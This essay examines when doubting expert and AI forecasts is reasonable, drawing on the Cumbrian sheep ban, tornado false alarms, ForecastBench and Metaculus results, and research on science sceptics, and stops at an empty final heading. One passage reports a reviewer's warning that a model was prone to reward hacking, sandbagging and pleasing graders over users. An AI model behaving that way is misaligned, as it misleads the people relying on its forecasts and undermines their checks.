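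The argument from hidden bias is more convincing for moral questions than for forecasts. If the mere possibility of a hidden bias made it reasonable to disbelieve a forecast, people could reasonably disbelieve any forecaster, however good her record. Suspicion of such a bias may be a good reason to refuse the hydrologists power over the town, even if it is a poor reason to reject their 40 per cent forecast.

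A soft paternalist can accept most of this, since she doesn't claim that experts should rule. Estlund allows paternalism in special cases of a "competence gap", as with children. But if his argument is right, she can't infer the hydrologists' right to block the vote from their superior knowledge alone. She has to show that the voters are uninformed, and then that the hydrologists are the right people to step in.

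### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In spring 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers graze sheep. Scientists first said there would be no effects. But on 20 June the government banned the sale and movement of sheep in several affected areas, according to *Misunderstanding Science?* (2010), a blog summary of research by the sociologist Brian Wynne.

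Scientists expected the ban to be short. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* explains that officials assumed caesium levels would fall below the limit within three weeks, because lambs lose about half of the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. The restrictions initially covered more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the United Kingdom's flock.

The forecast was wrong only because the lambs kept eating caesium. Scientists believed that the caesium would become fixed in the soil and stay out of the new grass, because they had seen this happen on lowland farms. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* notes that those soils were rich in clay, whose particles hold caesium. The hill soils were peaty, so caesium kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the sheep.

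Fourteen years later, restrictions still applied to 389 upland farms and about 232,000 sheep, according to edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected*. Nuclear Monitor reports that the restrictions ended in Northern Ireland in 2000 and in Scotland about a decade later. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the three-week forecast.

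The farmers knew their land and their animals. Wynne describes a trial in which scientists spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would bind the caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep, which are used to roaming, would lose condition in pens, and the scientists eventually gave up the trial. Presumably few farmers knew how caesium behaves in peat, but a farmer who asked whether anyone had tested the forecast on land like his would have found its weak point.

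Many farmers also suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, had caused some of the contamination. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne argues that the public's acceptance of science depends mainly on trust in scientific institutions, and that this trust depends on the social relationships and identities people feel are at stake. People who have had bad dealings with an institution may therefore doubt its next forecast before looking at the evidence. That can be reasonable, since those dealings are a kind of track record, although an institution's secrecy about reactors is weak evidence of how well it can predict caesium levels in sheep.

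By February 1988 the government was more cautious, and said in a written answer that officials were avoiding "premature predictions" until they had more results (Hansard, 1988). *The science of the lambs* quotes a local farmers' union representative who welcomed the new modesty: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" In the same written answer, the government rejected a landowners' association's claim about caesium in soil because it relied on US research on silt loam, in conditions unlike those in Britain's peaty uplands. A farmer could have made the same kind of objection to the original forecast.

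The Cumbrian case shows that laypeople can have good grounds for doubting what experts say about a particular place. It can't show how often such doubts are correct, since sociologists took an interest in Cumbria partly because the experts had been so wrong. The forecast was also reassuring, so a farmer who doubted it would have prepared for a longer ban, whereas a town that doubts a flood warning prepares less.

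### Do false alarms justify doubt?

Forecasters can also lose people's trust by warning of disasters that don't happen. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter examined casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher had 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more expected injuries. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms, even though issuing fewer warnings means missing more storms.

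Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behaviour from casualties, and later research has had mixed results. One difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, some residents will think the warning was right and others will think it was wrong. Researchers have also found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not how high they thought the ratio was. This is puzzling if people ignore warnings because they keep count of the false ones. Perhaps they form a general impression that they can't put into figures, or perhaps counties with different ratios also differ in some other way.

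Even if false alarms do make people respond less to warnings, responding less may be reasonable. Suppose that 90 of every 100 tornado warnings are false in one county and 70 in another. A warning then means a 10 per cent chance of a tornado in the first county and 30 per cent in the second. Someone who would shelter only if the chance were at least 20 per cent should respond only in the second. But half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience compared with losing a life, so most people's threshold is far below 10 per cent, and they should shelter in both. Moving a town off its flood plain is far more expensive, so a record of false alarms could reasonably change that decision.

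False alarms count against the forecasters themselves only when there are more of them than the stated probabilities implied.

### Unreasonable doubt

Some doubts rest on almost no evidence. Suppose a voter hears from four neighbours that a rival developer is paying the hydrologists. Goldman uses rumours to illustrate that a story gains no credibility when people who merely heard it repeat it. If all four neighbours got the story from one anonymous post, they give the voter no more evidence than the post itself. She might reasonably ask who paid for the study, but her doubt is no longer reasonable if she can look up the funders and doesn't bother, or if she finds no developer among them and still believes the rumour.

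Other people doubt only the forecasts they dislike. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, discusses a father who has repeatedly heard from sources he has every reason to trust that his son is dead, but who tries to go on believing he is alive "come what may". She says that if he really cannot accept the news, he cannot be conscientious about the evidence, and so he cannot be rational. Voters are rarely in such distress, but a voter does something similar if she accepts the hydrologists' method when it shows that her street is safe and calls it guesswork when it shows that her street will flood. Whatever the river is like, she will think it safer than the evidence suggests.

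She might argue that she needs more proof to give up her home than to stay in it. Because she would lose a lot by moving, it is fair for her to set a higher threshold, but that doesn't give her a reason to think a flood is less likely.

An observer can't easily recognise this kind of doubt from a single refusal, because the voter may raise the same objections as someone who has honestly examined the method. The observer could try to tell them apart by asking both, before the hydrologists publish their figure, whether they trust the method.

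## Is AI forecasting good enough that doubting it shows ignorance?

AI forecasting is good enough that doubting it about a routine matter in the next few months, without a particular reason, is probably a mistake. By the end of 2026, the best AI systems predicted such events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. But a society usually has to make larger decisions, such as whether to build on its flood plain, and wants to know what would happen over decades if it did. Researchers have barely tested AI systems on questions like that, so someone who doubts the answers may know as much as anyone about how reliable they are.

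Most of these systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They search the news and other data for relevant information, write out some reasoning and give a probability. Because they answer hundreds of questions at once, they quickly build the kind of track record that Goldman wanted novices to look for.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, they take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. A forecaster's score is the average of these squares over all her questions. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A hydrologist who gives a 40 per cent chance of a flood scores 0.36 if it comes and 0.16 if it doesn't.

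A forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If the true chance is q and she states p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when p equals q. A hydrologist who believes the probability is 40 per cent but announces 70 per cent to frighten the town should therefore expect to score 0.33 instead of 0.24.

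A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. One prompt given to a model in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) states that a good Brier score requires both calibration and "resolution", which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A hydrologist who gives every town the base rate of 10 per cent is perfectly calibrated if a tenth of them flood, but her forecasts don't help residents judge whether their town will be one of them.

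### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison of AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet. The organisers generate "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and take "market" questions from platforms where people bet on future events or estimate their chances.

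In October 2025 the best language model was still clearly less accurate than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, a gap of 0.02 would mean the model's were typically off by about 14 percentage points. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

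AI systems likely caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, looks for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its comparison with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that equally accurate forecasters would often differ by at least this much through luck. This does not prove equal accuracy, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

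The human scores are also old, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that those superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions, so the organisers have to estimate how hard each set of questions was and adjust the scores. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, complains in *Not So Fast* that the people in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

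### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and people answer the same questions in the same months, so AI isn't compared with old human results. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and its team of professional forecasters by mid-2027.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions that resolved between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them, and compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

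| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros still beat the bots in both 2026 tournaments, but by so little that luck could easily explain the difference. In spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in summer.

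Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. An AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In the previous cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

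Winning a single cup is weak evidence, because hundreds of people enter and someone has to be lucky. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares these wins to "exhibition results". Entrants may also improve their chance of winning by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which many questions depend on an election that could go either way. If there are ten such questions, a careful forecaster answers 50 per cent to each and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers with certainty does worse on average, but has an even chance of scoring 0, which is perfect, rather than 1.

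The average results are better evidence than the cup, and they support the same conclusion. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and the best people are now very close in accuracy.

### Copied and leaked answers

Some of this accuracy may come from the people the AI systems compete against. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August had beaten the market price, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters, who were among the 527, came close, as did one of Cassi's systems.

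Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting American interest-rate decisions. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

An AI forecasting system that owes much of its accuracy to market prices will probably be less accurate on questions that have no market. Nobody runs a large betting market, for example, on what will happen to one town if it builds on its flood plain. Where market prices do exist, someone who only wants an accurate number has no reason to mind that the system uses them.

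Researchers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time. These "backtests" give quick results, but they often leak the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a model with evidence that the examiner already has the answer can deduce that it is no. They estimate that at least 10 per cent of the questions in one published test were trivial for a similar reason. Searches restricted to old documents also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, because the search engine's ranking reflected the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

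ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid most of this because nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts. A voter who hears that an AI system "would have predicted" the last ten floods should ask whether it made those predictions before the floods.

### What forty forecasts can show

Even an honest live record reveals less than people tend to expect. Suppose an AI system has given a 70 per cent chance to 40 different events. If it is perfectly calibrated, about 28 of them should happen, but luck will usually move the total a little. The standard error, which measures how far the observed frequency typically strays, is

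√(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 points. Anything from 23 to 33 events would be unsurprising. A record of this size can't distinguish a calibrated system from one whose 70 per cent events really happen 60 per cent of the time. To bring the standard error down to 2 points, the system would need about 525 such forecasts.

The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. If the 40 questions fall into ten groups of four, and the four questions in each group always turn out the same way, the record provides only ten independent outcomes and the standard error doubles to about 14 points.

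The difficulty is worse for rare disasters. Suppose a system gives each of 40 towns a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and none of them has one. That would happen about 67 per cent of the time if the system were right, and about 30 per cent of the time if the real risk were 3 per cent. The record is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is 1 per cent rather than 3, yet the difference could decide a vote on precautions. If precautions cost a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold for taking them is 2 per cent, so they are worth taking at 3 per cent but not at 1.

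### Forecasts about a choice

A town deciding whether to build needs a conditional forecast of the chance of a flood if it builds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Newer systems are presumably better, but the staff wouldn't guess whether they matched an average smart person, and thought that top superforecasters still did better. The institute is preparing a proper test.

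A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. If towns that build on flood plains tend to be short of money and neglect their drains, floods would be common in those towns even if building there didn't cause them. A rich town with good drains would then learn little from a forecast of flooding in such towns. It wants to know what difference its own decision would make, which is a causal question. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, offers separate tools for conditional and causal questions. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends one for conditions that customers can't control and another for choices that are up to them.

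One approach to the causal question is to forecast the outcome for every combination of relevant facts, such as the state of the drains and the height of the embankments, and then compare forecasts that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, but cites no study of how well it works.

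Such a study would be difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. If the town builds on higher ground, it never finds out what would have happened to houses by the river. The empty fields may still flood, which would be some evidence, but the embankments that the town didn't build would have changed the river's flow. After a country leaves a trade bloc, it has even less evidence of what would have happened if it had stayed. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which they can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what follows. This should show whether AI systems are worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones, at least in a world much simpler than the real one.

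Some forecasts also change what they predict. Suppose the town builds by the river despite the warning, but the home buyers read it, raise their floors and clear the ditches. If that prevents the damage, the forecast will look like a false alarm. A forecast can also help make itself true, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it. Tournaments hardly test these effects, since a bot's forecast of Tesla's sales doesn't change how many cars Tesla sells. The effects will matter more when governments act on AI forecasts, and the AI forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

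The Metaculus Cup covers four months. A forecaster at Mantic, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks people are still better over periods of years, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Forecasts generally become less accurate further into the future. The Hindustan Times article also mentions a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

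The evidence about human forecasters is thin too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later it could score only 38 near-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on those questions. Developers also replace AI systems so often that by the time anyone can check a thirty-year forecast, the system that made it will probably have been out of use for decades.

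### When many systems make the same mistake

As the example of the guru's followers showed, agreement among experts counts for less when their opinions depend on one another. AI forecasters are trained on much of the same text and use much of the same news. Metaculus runs 65 of its own bots with different language models but the same instructions, which include the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is usually good advice, and skilled human forecasters follow it too. But when something unprecedented happens, the bots are all likely to be wrong in the same direction.

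According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The essay counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics within the year. Some experts reply that events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, and that the different parts of AI progress are so closely linked that these misses may be one mistake. That is a fair defence, but by the same reasoning, twenty correct forecasts about closely linked events are much weaker evidence of skill than twenty independent ones.

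Averaging many forecasts removes only the errors that they don't share. Wilson reports that the ten best bots almost matched the Pros in the summer 2026 tournament, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots made the larger team worse, but if their errors had been independent, and as often too high as too low, most of those errors should have cancelled out. One developer, whose bot came eleventh in spring, added the model Grok to his system because its errors were less like those of the other models.

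Prediction markets may not remain an independent check on AI forecasts either. A co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate these markets. A bot that uses market prices would then be relying mostly on other bots' forecasts.

None of this supports a voter who thinks a flood warning is exaggerated. If AI systems share a tendency to predict that things will stay as they are, they should predict too few disasters. A warning they give despite that tendency would then deserve more attention.

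### Is an accurate forecaster also honest?

A very good forecaster can still lie about a particular forecast. Suppose the company that runs a flood-forecasting system also owns the higher ground where the town might build. If it published a thousand honest forecasts about rainfall and oil prices and one false forecast about the town, its Brier score would hardly change. A forecasting record is therefore evidence of honesty only on questions like the ones it contains, and forecasters rarely have anything to gain by misleading people on tournament questions.

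The system itself could also cause the problem. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi reviewed OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He warned that it was prone to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way its designers didn't intend) and sandbagging (performing below its real ability). He thought it was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, even when that wasn't what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement of a general-purpose model, and he wasn't testing its forecasts. But a tendency to please graders would be especially worrying in a long-range forecast, because nobody can check the forecast against the river for thirty years, and until then it can be judged only by whether the people who asked for it liked the answer.

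AI forecasters usually write out their reasons, which Hindustan Times calls a useful trait for persuading decision-makers. Readers can check the facts in these reasons, but the reasons may not describe what produced the forecast. A comparison with market prices, rather than its written reasons, showed how closely GPT-4.5's forecasts followed the market. The Financial Times' system was more helpful because its written reasons included its reliance on the market.

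Outsiders can test an AI system's explanation by removing a piece of evidence and running the system again with no memory of its earlier answer. They can't do this with a hydrologist, who can't forget evidence on request. Suppose the system gives a forecast of 40 per cent and lists an old parish record of a flood as its main reason. If the forecast is still 40 per cent without the record, the record was probably not the real reason.

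The people who write a system's instructions can also influence its answer. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's staff what would happen if someone told an AI forecaster to assume very fast AI progress. They said the forecaster just raises its figures on every question about AI without properly working out what the assumption implies. So a town should ask to see the instructions along with the forecast, and ideally have someone else run the same system with their own instructions.

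### The case for deferring

The strongest case for deferring to an AI system would rest on a long public record of its forecasts on similar questions, checked by outsiders. Suppose a system estimates the chance that each of several thousand towns will flood in the coming year. A university chooses the towns, stores the forecasts before the rainy season and publishes all the results. Of the 500 towns the system gave a 40 per cent chance, 205 (41 per cent) flooded.

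A voter in a similar town who still puts the year's risk at 10 per cent is in a weak position. The standard error is about 2 points. A single storm can flood many towns, so the cases aren't fully independent, but even with only 50 independent cases the standard error would be about 7 points, and 10 per cent would still be far outside the plausible range. She can't just reply that AI systems make mistakes, because the record already includes their mistakes. As with the hydrologists' record in 20 other towns, she needs a reason to think that her town is different.

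Records like this are becoming cheaper to build. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A council could therefore ask the same system about hundreds of other towns and publish the answers before the outcomes are known. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces that Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question in a public contest that runs through 2027, but those questions must all resolve within the year.

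No such record exists for a thirty-year forecast of what will happen if a town builds. The voter has no record on such questions either, so the system's lack of a record doesn't make her guess better than its forecast, but it does give her a reason not to accept the system's figure in full. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of a flood at 40 per cent, and she thinks it equally likely that the system is right and that it has no skill on questions of this kind. She should then average its figure with the base rate, as some voters did with the hydrologists' forecast, and vote to build. The tournament results don't show how much she should trust the system, so two voters who have read all of them could trust it to different degrees and vote differently.

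## Do people who reject expert predictions know less than those who accept them?

On some subjects, people who reject expert views know slightly less on average than those who accept them. On others there is hardly any difference, and the people who know most about science are the most divided. Most of this research is about people who reject scientific findings, such as that genetically modified food is safe to eat, rather than forecasts. The differences are also small, so they are little help in judging how much any particular sceptic knows.

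### Opponents who know less

*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies of people who oppose a scientific consensus. In the first two, 3,249 American adults each said how strongly they supported or opposed the scientific position on one of seven issues, including vaccination, nuclear power and evolution. They rated their understanding of the issue and then took a 34-question true-or-false science quiz. The more strongly people opposed the consensus, the better they thought they understood the issue and the worse they did on the quiz.

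Anyone can claim to understand something, so in a third study 1,173 people could bet on scoring above average. Stronger opponents tended to earn less because they overestimated their knowledge. Dolan (2022) reports in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* that the researchers found a similar pattern in the summer of 2020, when they asked 501 people about a future COVID-19 vaccine, and again in September, when they asked 695 people about policies to limit the disease. But Light told Dolan that the pattern doesn't hold for every issue, with climate change a notable exception.

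Some of the same researchers had already found this pattern for genetically modified food. In a representative sample of 501 American adults, people scored an average of 1.35 points lower on a science test, which ran from −45 to 45, for each step up a seven-point scale of opposition. The most extreme opponents scored about 8 points lower than people with no opposition. But opposition accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in scores, so many strong opponents must have done better than many supporters. About nine in ten people in the sample objected to the food at least somewhat.

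These tests are also a poor measure of whether someone has understood a particular warning. One of Light's questions was whether all insects have eight legs. A voter could get that wrong and still have read every page of the hydrologists' report on her town's flood plain. Also, experts on genetically modified food are reassuring people rather than warning them. Someone who knows little science and is wary of anything unfamiliar might reject that reassurance but take a flood warning seriously.

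Supporters of science can also be overconfident. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* links confidence to how extreme a person's attitude is, and support can be extreme too.

### Sceptics who know more

If people underestimated climate change because they didn't understand the science, those who understood more science should be more worried. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, answered questions about basic science and solved 14 mathematical problems.

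People who scored higher on the science and mathematics tests were very slightly less worried. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science and −0.09 for mathematics, on a scale from −1 to 1, so each accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in concern between people. Concern varied far more with people's values. Those who favoured social hierarchy and individual self-reliance rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective action rated it at 7.4. Higher combined scores on the two tests went with slightly more concern among people who favoured equality and collective action (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among people who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance (−0.12). The two groups therefore disagreed most among the people who scored highest, and Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

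Kahan and colleagues suggest that people fit their beliefs to those of their friends and coworkers. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may find that his coworkers avoid him. Someone who is good at reasoning can use that skill to explain away awkward evidence. Kahan and colleagues offer this as a provisional explanation and call for experiments.

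The experiments have had mixed results. Kahan and other colleagues later gave Americans tables of invented data and asked what the data showed. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the table was about a skin cream. When it was about a ban on carrying guns, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Perhaps people who know a lot about science also follow politics more closely, and so know better what their own side thinks.

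A rating of "how much risk" also reflects what a person expects to happen and how bad they think it would be. Two people might agree on how much the sea will rise and still give different ratings because one cares more about the coast. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore reflect different values, which more scientific knowledge would not remove.

*Due deference to denialism* argues that political allegiance predicts which side people take in such disputes, but knowledge and rationality do not. This claim is too broad for genetically modified food, where knowledge predicts opinion a little. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more likely to agree that the food is safe, but people who knew more about global warming were less likely to agree that humans cause it.

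*Due deference to denialism* also draws on research by Kahan, which found that climate sceptics who know a lot of science are quite good at saying what climate scientists believe, for instance about the effects of carbon dioxide. These sceptics may be badly wrong, but they have understood the warning and still don't believe it.

### Telling people what the experts think

Many sceptics don't know what the experts think, though, and might change their minds if told. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the views of economists with those of a representative sample of Americans and found an average gap of 35 percentage points. The economists were 41 senior academics, who answered 19 questions (Chicago Booth, *Economists versus everyone else*). About three-quarters of the public thought a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing jobs, compared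 with 11 per cent of the economists.

Lack of knowledge seems to explain little of the gap between economists' views and those of other Americans. Americans with graduate degrees were only slightly closer to the economists than other people were, and telling people the expert view made little difference. Sapienza and Zingales also point out that the gap was widest on the questions where economists agreed most and had written most. They think people doubt assumptions that economists leave unstated. For example, an economist might say that a new tax would leave most people better off if the government returned the money to them. A voter could accept the reasoning and still vote against the tax because she expects the government to keep the money.

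Later work suggests that people are somewhat easier to persuade. Smith (2024), in *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap?*, showed members of the public a single economist's opinion and found that it shifted their views. The same opinion was more persuasive when it came from a woman. But Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, found that people revised their beliefs no more after hearing economists' opinions than after hearing the general public's.

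Meyers and colleagues made people more receptive to the economists by first showing them that they knew less than they thought. This worked even when the subject they overestimated their knowledge of was unrelated to the economic question. Someone who defers to an economist about trade after finding she can't explain an unrelated subject has become humbler without learning anything about trade. Her new opinion may be more accurate, but she doesn't understand the reasons for it any better.

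The largest recent experiment on expert agreement, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), recruited 10,527 people online. On average, participants guessed that about 85 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. One group then read that the true figure is 97 per cent, while a control group read a different message.

The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations. The last column below converts each effect into the share of the control group that an average reader of the message would exceed, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would give a share of 50 per cent.

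| What the message might change | Effect | Share of control group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

Most people learned what the scientists think, but their own beliefs changed much less and their support for action hardly changed. Two-thirds had university degrees, so many presumably accepted climate change already, which left less room for change. The message was no less effective for people on the political right or for those who distrusted climate scientists. These groups corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their estimates had been less accurate. Telling people about a consensus is inexpensive and apparently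 harmless, but not knowing about it seems to explain only a small part of why people reject it.

### Asking people for their reasons

A quiz score can't show whether someone doubts a forecast or accepts it but thinks the risk is worth taking. The researchers who studied genetically modified food asked another 537 Americans for their main reason for opposing it. Seventy-three per cent named health or food safety, and so disputed the experts' facts. The rest gave reasons such as religion, animal welfare or the environment. Someone who objects on religious grounds could accept everything the scientists say about safety and still refuse the food.

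Polls about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union came close to separating the two grounds for rejecting a forecast, disbelief and willingness to accept the predicted harm. That April the Treasury predicted that leaving would eventually cost the equivalent of £4,300 a year for each household. Shortly before the vote, about seven in ten people told Ipsos MORI that this claim was false. In 2017 YouGov asked Leave voters whether significant damage to the economy would be a price worth paying for leaving, and 61 per cent said it would.

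Neither poll shows why people rejected the warning, because the same person could disbelieve it, as in the first poll, and also think the loss was worth it, as in the second. Suppose that 100 Leave voters had answered both questions, and that 70 of them disbelieved the forecast and 61 would have accepted the damage. Between 31 and 61 of them would then have given both answers. Disbelief could have been decisive only for those who doubted the forecast and would not have accepted the loss, a group of between 9 and 39 voters.

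To narrow that range, pollsters would have to ask the same people both questions, ideally before the vote. They should also specify a loss of the size the experts predict, since "significant damage" is vague. Even then, people who already know how they will vote may say they would accept any loss, because saying so has no consequences for them.

### What would an informed public choose?

Political scientists have two main methods of estimating how a public would vote if it knew more. One is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend together. The participants read briefing papers that advocates on each side have checked, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts and politicians, and then answer the same survey again. In October 1999, for example, a sample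 of Australians met in Canberra to discuss whether the country should become a republic. By the end, a clear majority were in favour. Two weeks later, about 55 per cent of the country's voters voted against it.

This doesn't prove that Australia would have voted yes if everyone had been informed. The method assumes that participants are like the people who stay at home, that the briefing papers are accurate and fair, and that people change their minds because of what they learn rather than to fit in with their group. Its great advantage for studying forecasts is that participants can listen to the experts and still disagree. If the town on the flood plain held a deliberative poll, a participant could question the hydrologists all weekend, decide that they had misjudged the new dam, and still count as informed.

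The second method is statistical, and researchers call its results "enlightened preferences". They survey people's opinions, test their political knowledge, and record characteristics such as age, income and education. They then predict how each person would vote if she had the opinions of the best-informed people who otherwise resemble her. Suppose the town has 60 tenants and 40 homeowners, and 52 of the 100 vote to build. Among the voters who know most about the scheme, 40 per cent of tenants and 55 per cent of homeowners are in favour. The estimate of the informed vote is

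0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 55% = 46%,

so the scheme would have lost. Scott Althaus applied this method to American opinion surveys and found that it usually moved the result by several percentage points, which was sometimes enough to produce a different majority.

The method assumes that uninformed tenants would think like well-informed ones if they learned more. That may be false. The well-informed tenants may have read about the scheme because they were already worried about floods, in which case their worry explains both their knowledge and their votes.

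The result also depends on the quiz questions. People who doubt the hydrologists can still correctly report the probability the hydrologists announced. But if the question is how likely a flood is, and the only correct answer is 40 per cent, every doubter loses a mark and disagreement is counted as ignorance. The model then estimates how the town would vote if everyone agreed with the hydrologists, rather than how it would vote if everyone were informed.

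People can also do well on a test of general political knowledge and still lack a specific fact that would change their minds. In an experiment Martin Gilens described in a 2001 article, telling Americans that foreign aid takes up less than 1 per cent of the federal budget made them less likely to want it cut. Facts like this had the most effect on people who already knew a lot about politics.

### Do people listen to AI?

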